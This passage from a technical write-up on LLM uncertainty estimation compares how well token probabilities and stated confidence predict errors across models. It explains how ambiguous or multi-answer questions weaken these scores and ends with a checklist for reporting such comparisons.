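The averages also combine models with different results. When questions had several right answers, the PRR of sequence probability fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 on average for the three smaller models. The published figures imply a fall from about 0.60 to 0.24 for the two strongest, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Strong models may know more of the acceptable answers and divide their probability among them. However, these two models made few errors, so their PRRs are less certain.

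Stated confidence varied even more between models. On questions with one right answer, its PRR was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

Ambiguous questions cause a different failure. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model might assume that the user means basketball and answer with 95% confidence. If only 40% of the people who ask this question mean basketball, and the answer is wrong for every other sport, then

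$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{intended reading}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reading}) = 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$$

Token probabilities and agreement among samples mostly reflect the 0.95, because the model tends to choose the same reading each time. In a typical trivia question the first factor is close to 1, so a score that ignores it can still perform well.

Ambiguity may therefore need its own estimate. *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes generating possible readings of the question without answering them, which also saves computation if the system will ask for clarification anyway. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines information about ambiguity with uncertainty scores, and reports better error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Some of its models need training questions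 labeled for ambiguity, which many applications won't have.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang end with a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probabilities. Combined with the other findings, it suggests that any comparison of confidence scores should report:

- the full prompts and decoding settings for the answers and for each score, and whether all the scores rate the same answers;
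- the formula that combines token probabilities;
- the grading rule, its cut-off or judging prompt, and its agreement with human markers;
- accuracy, AUROC and a calibration measure, with answer length as a baseline for the ranking;
- the number of distinct score values, and the treatment of ties and unusable replies;
- the data used to choose scales, thresholds and other settings, which should not include the test answers;
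- confidence intervals for the differences between methods, computed on the same answers;
- separate results for questions that are ambiguous or have several right answers.
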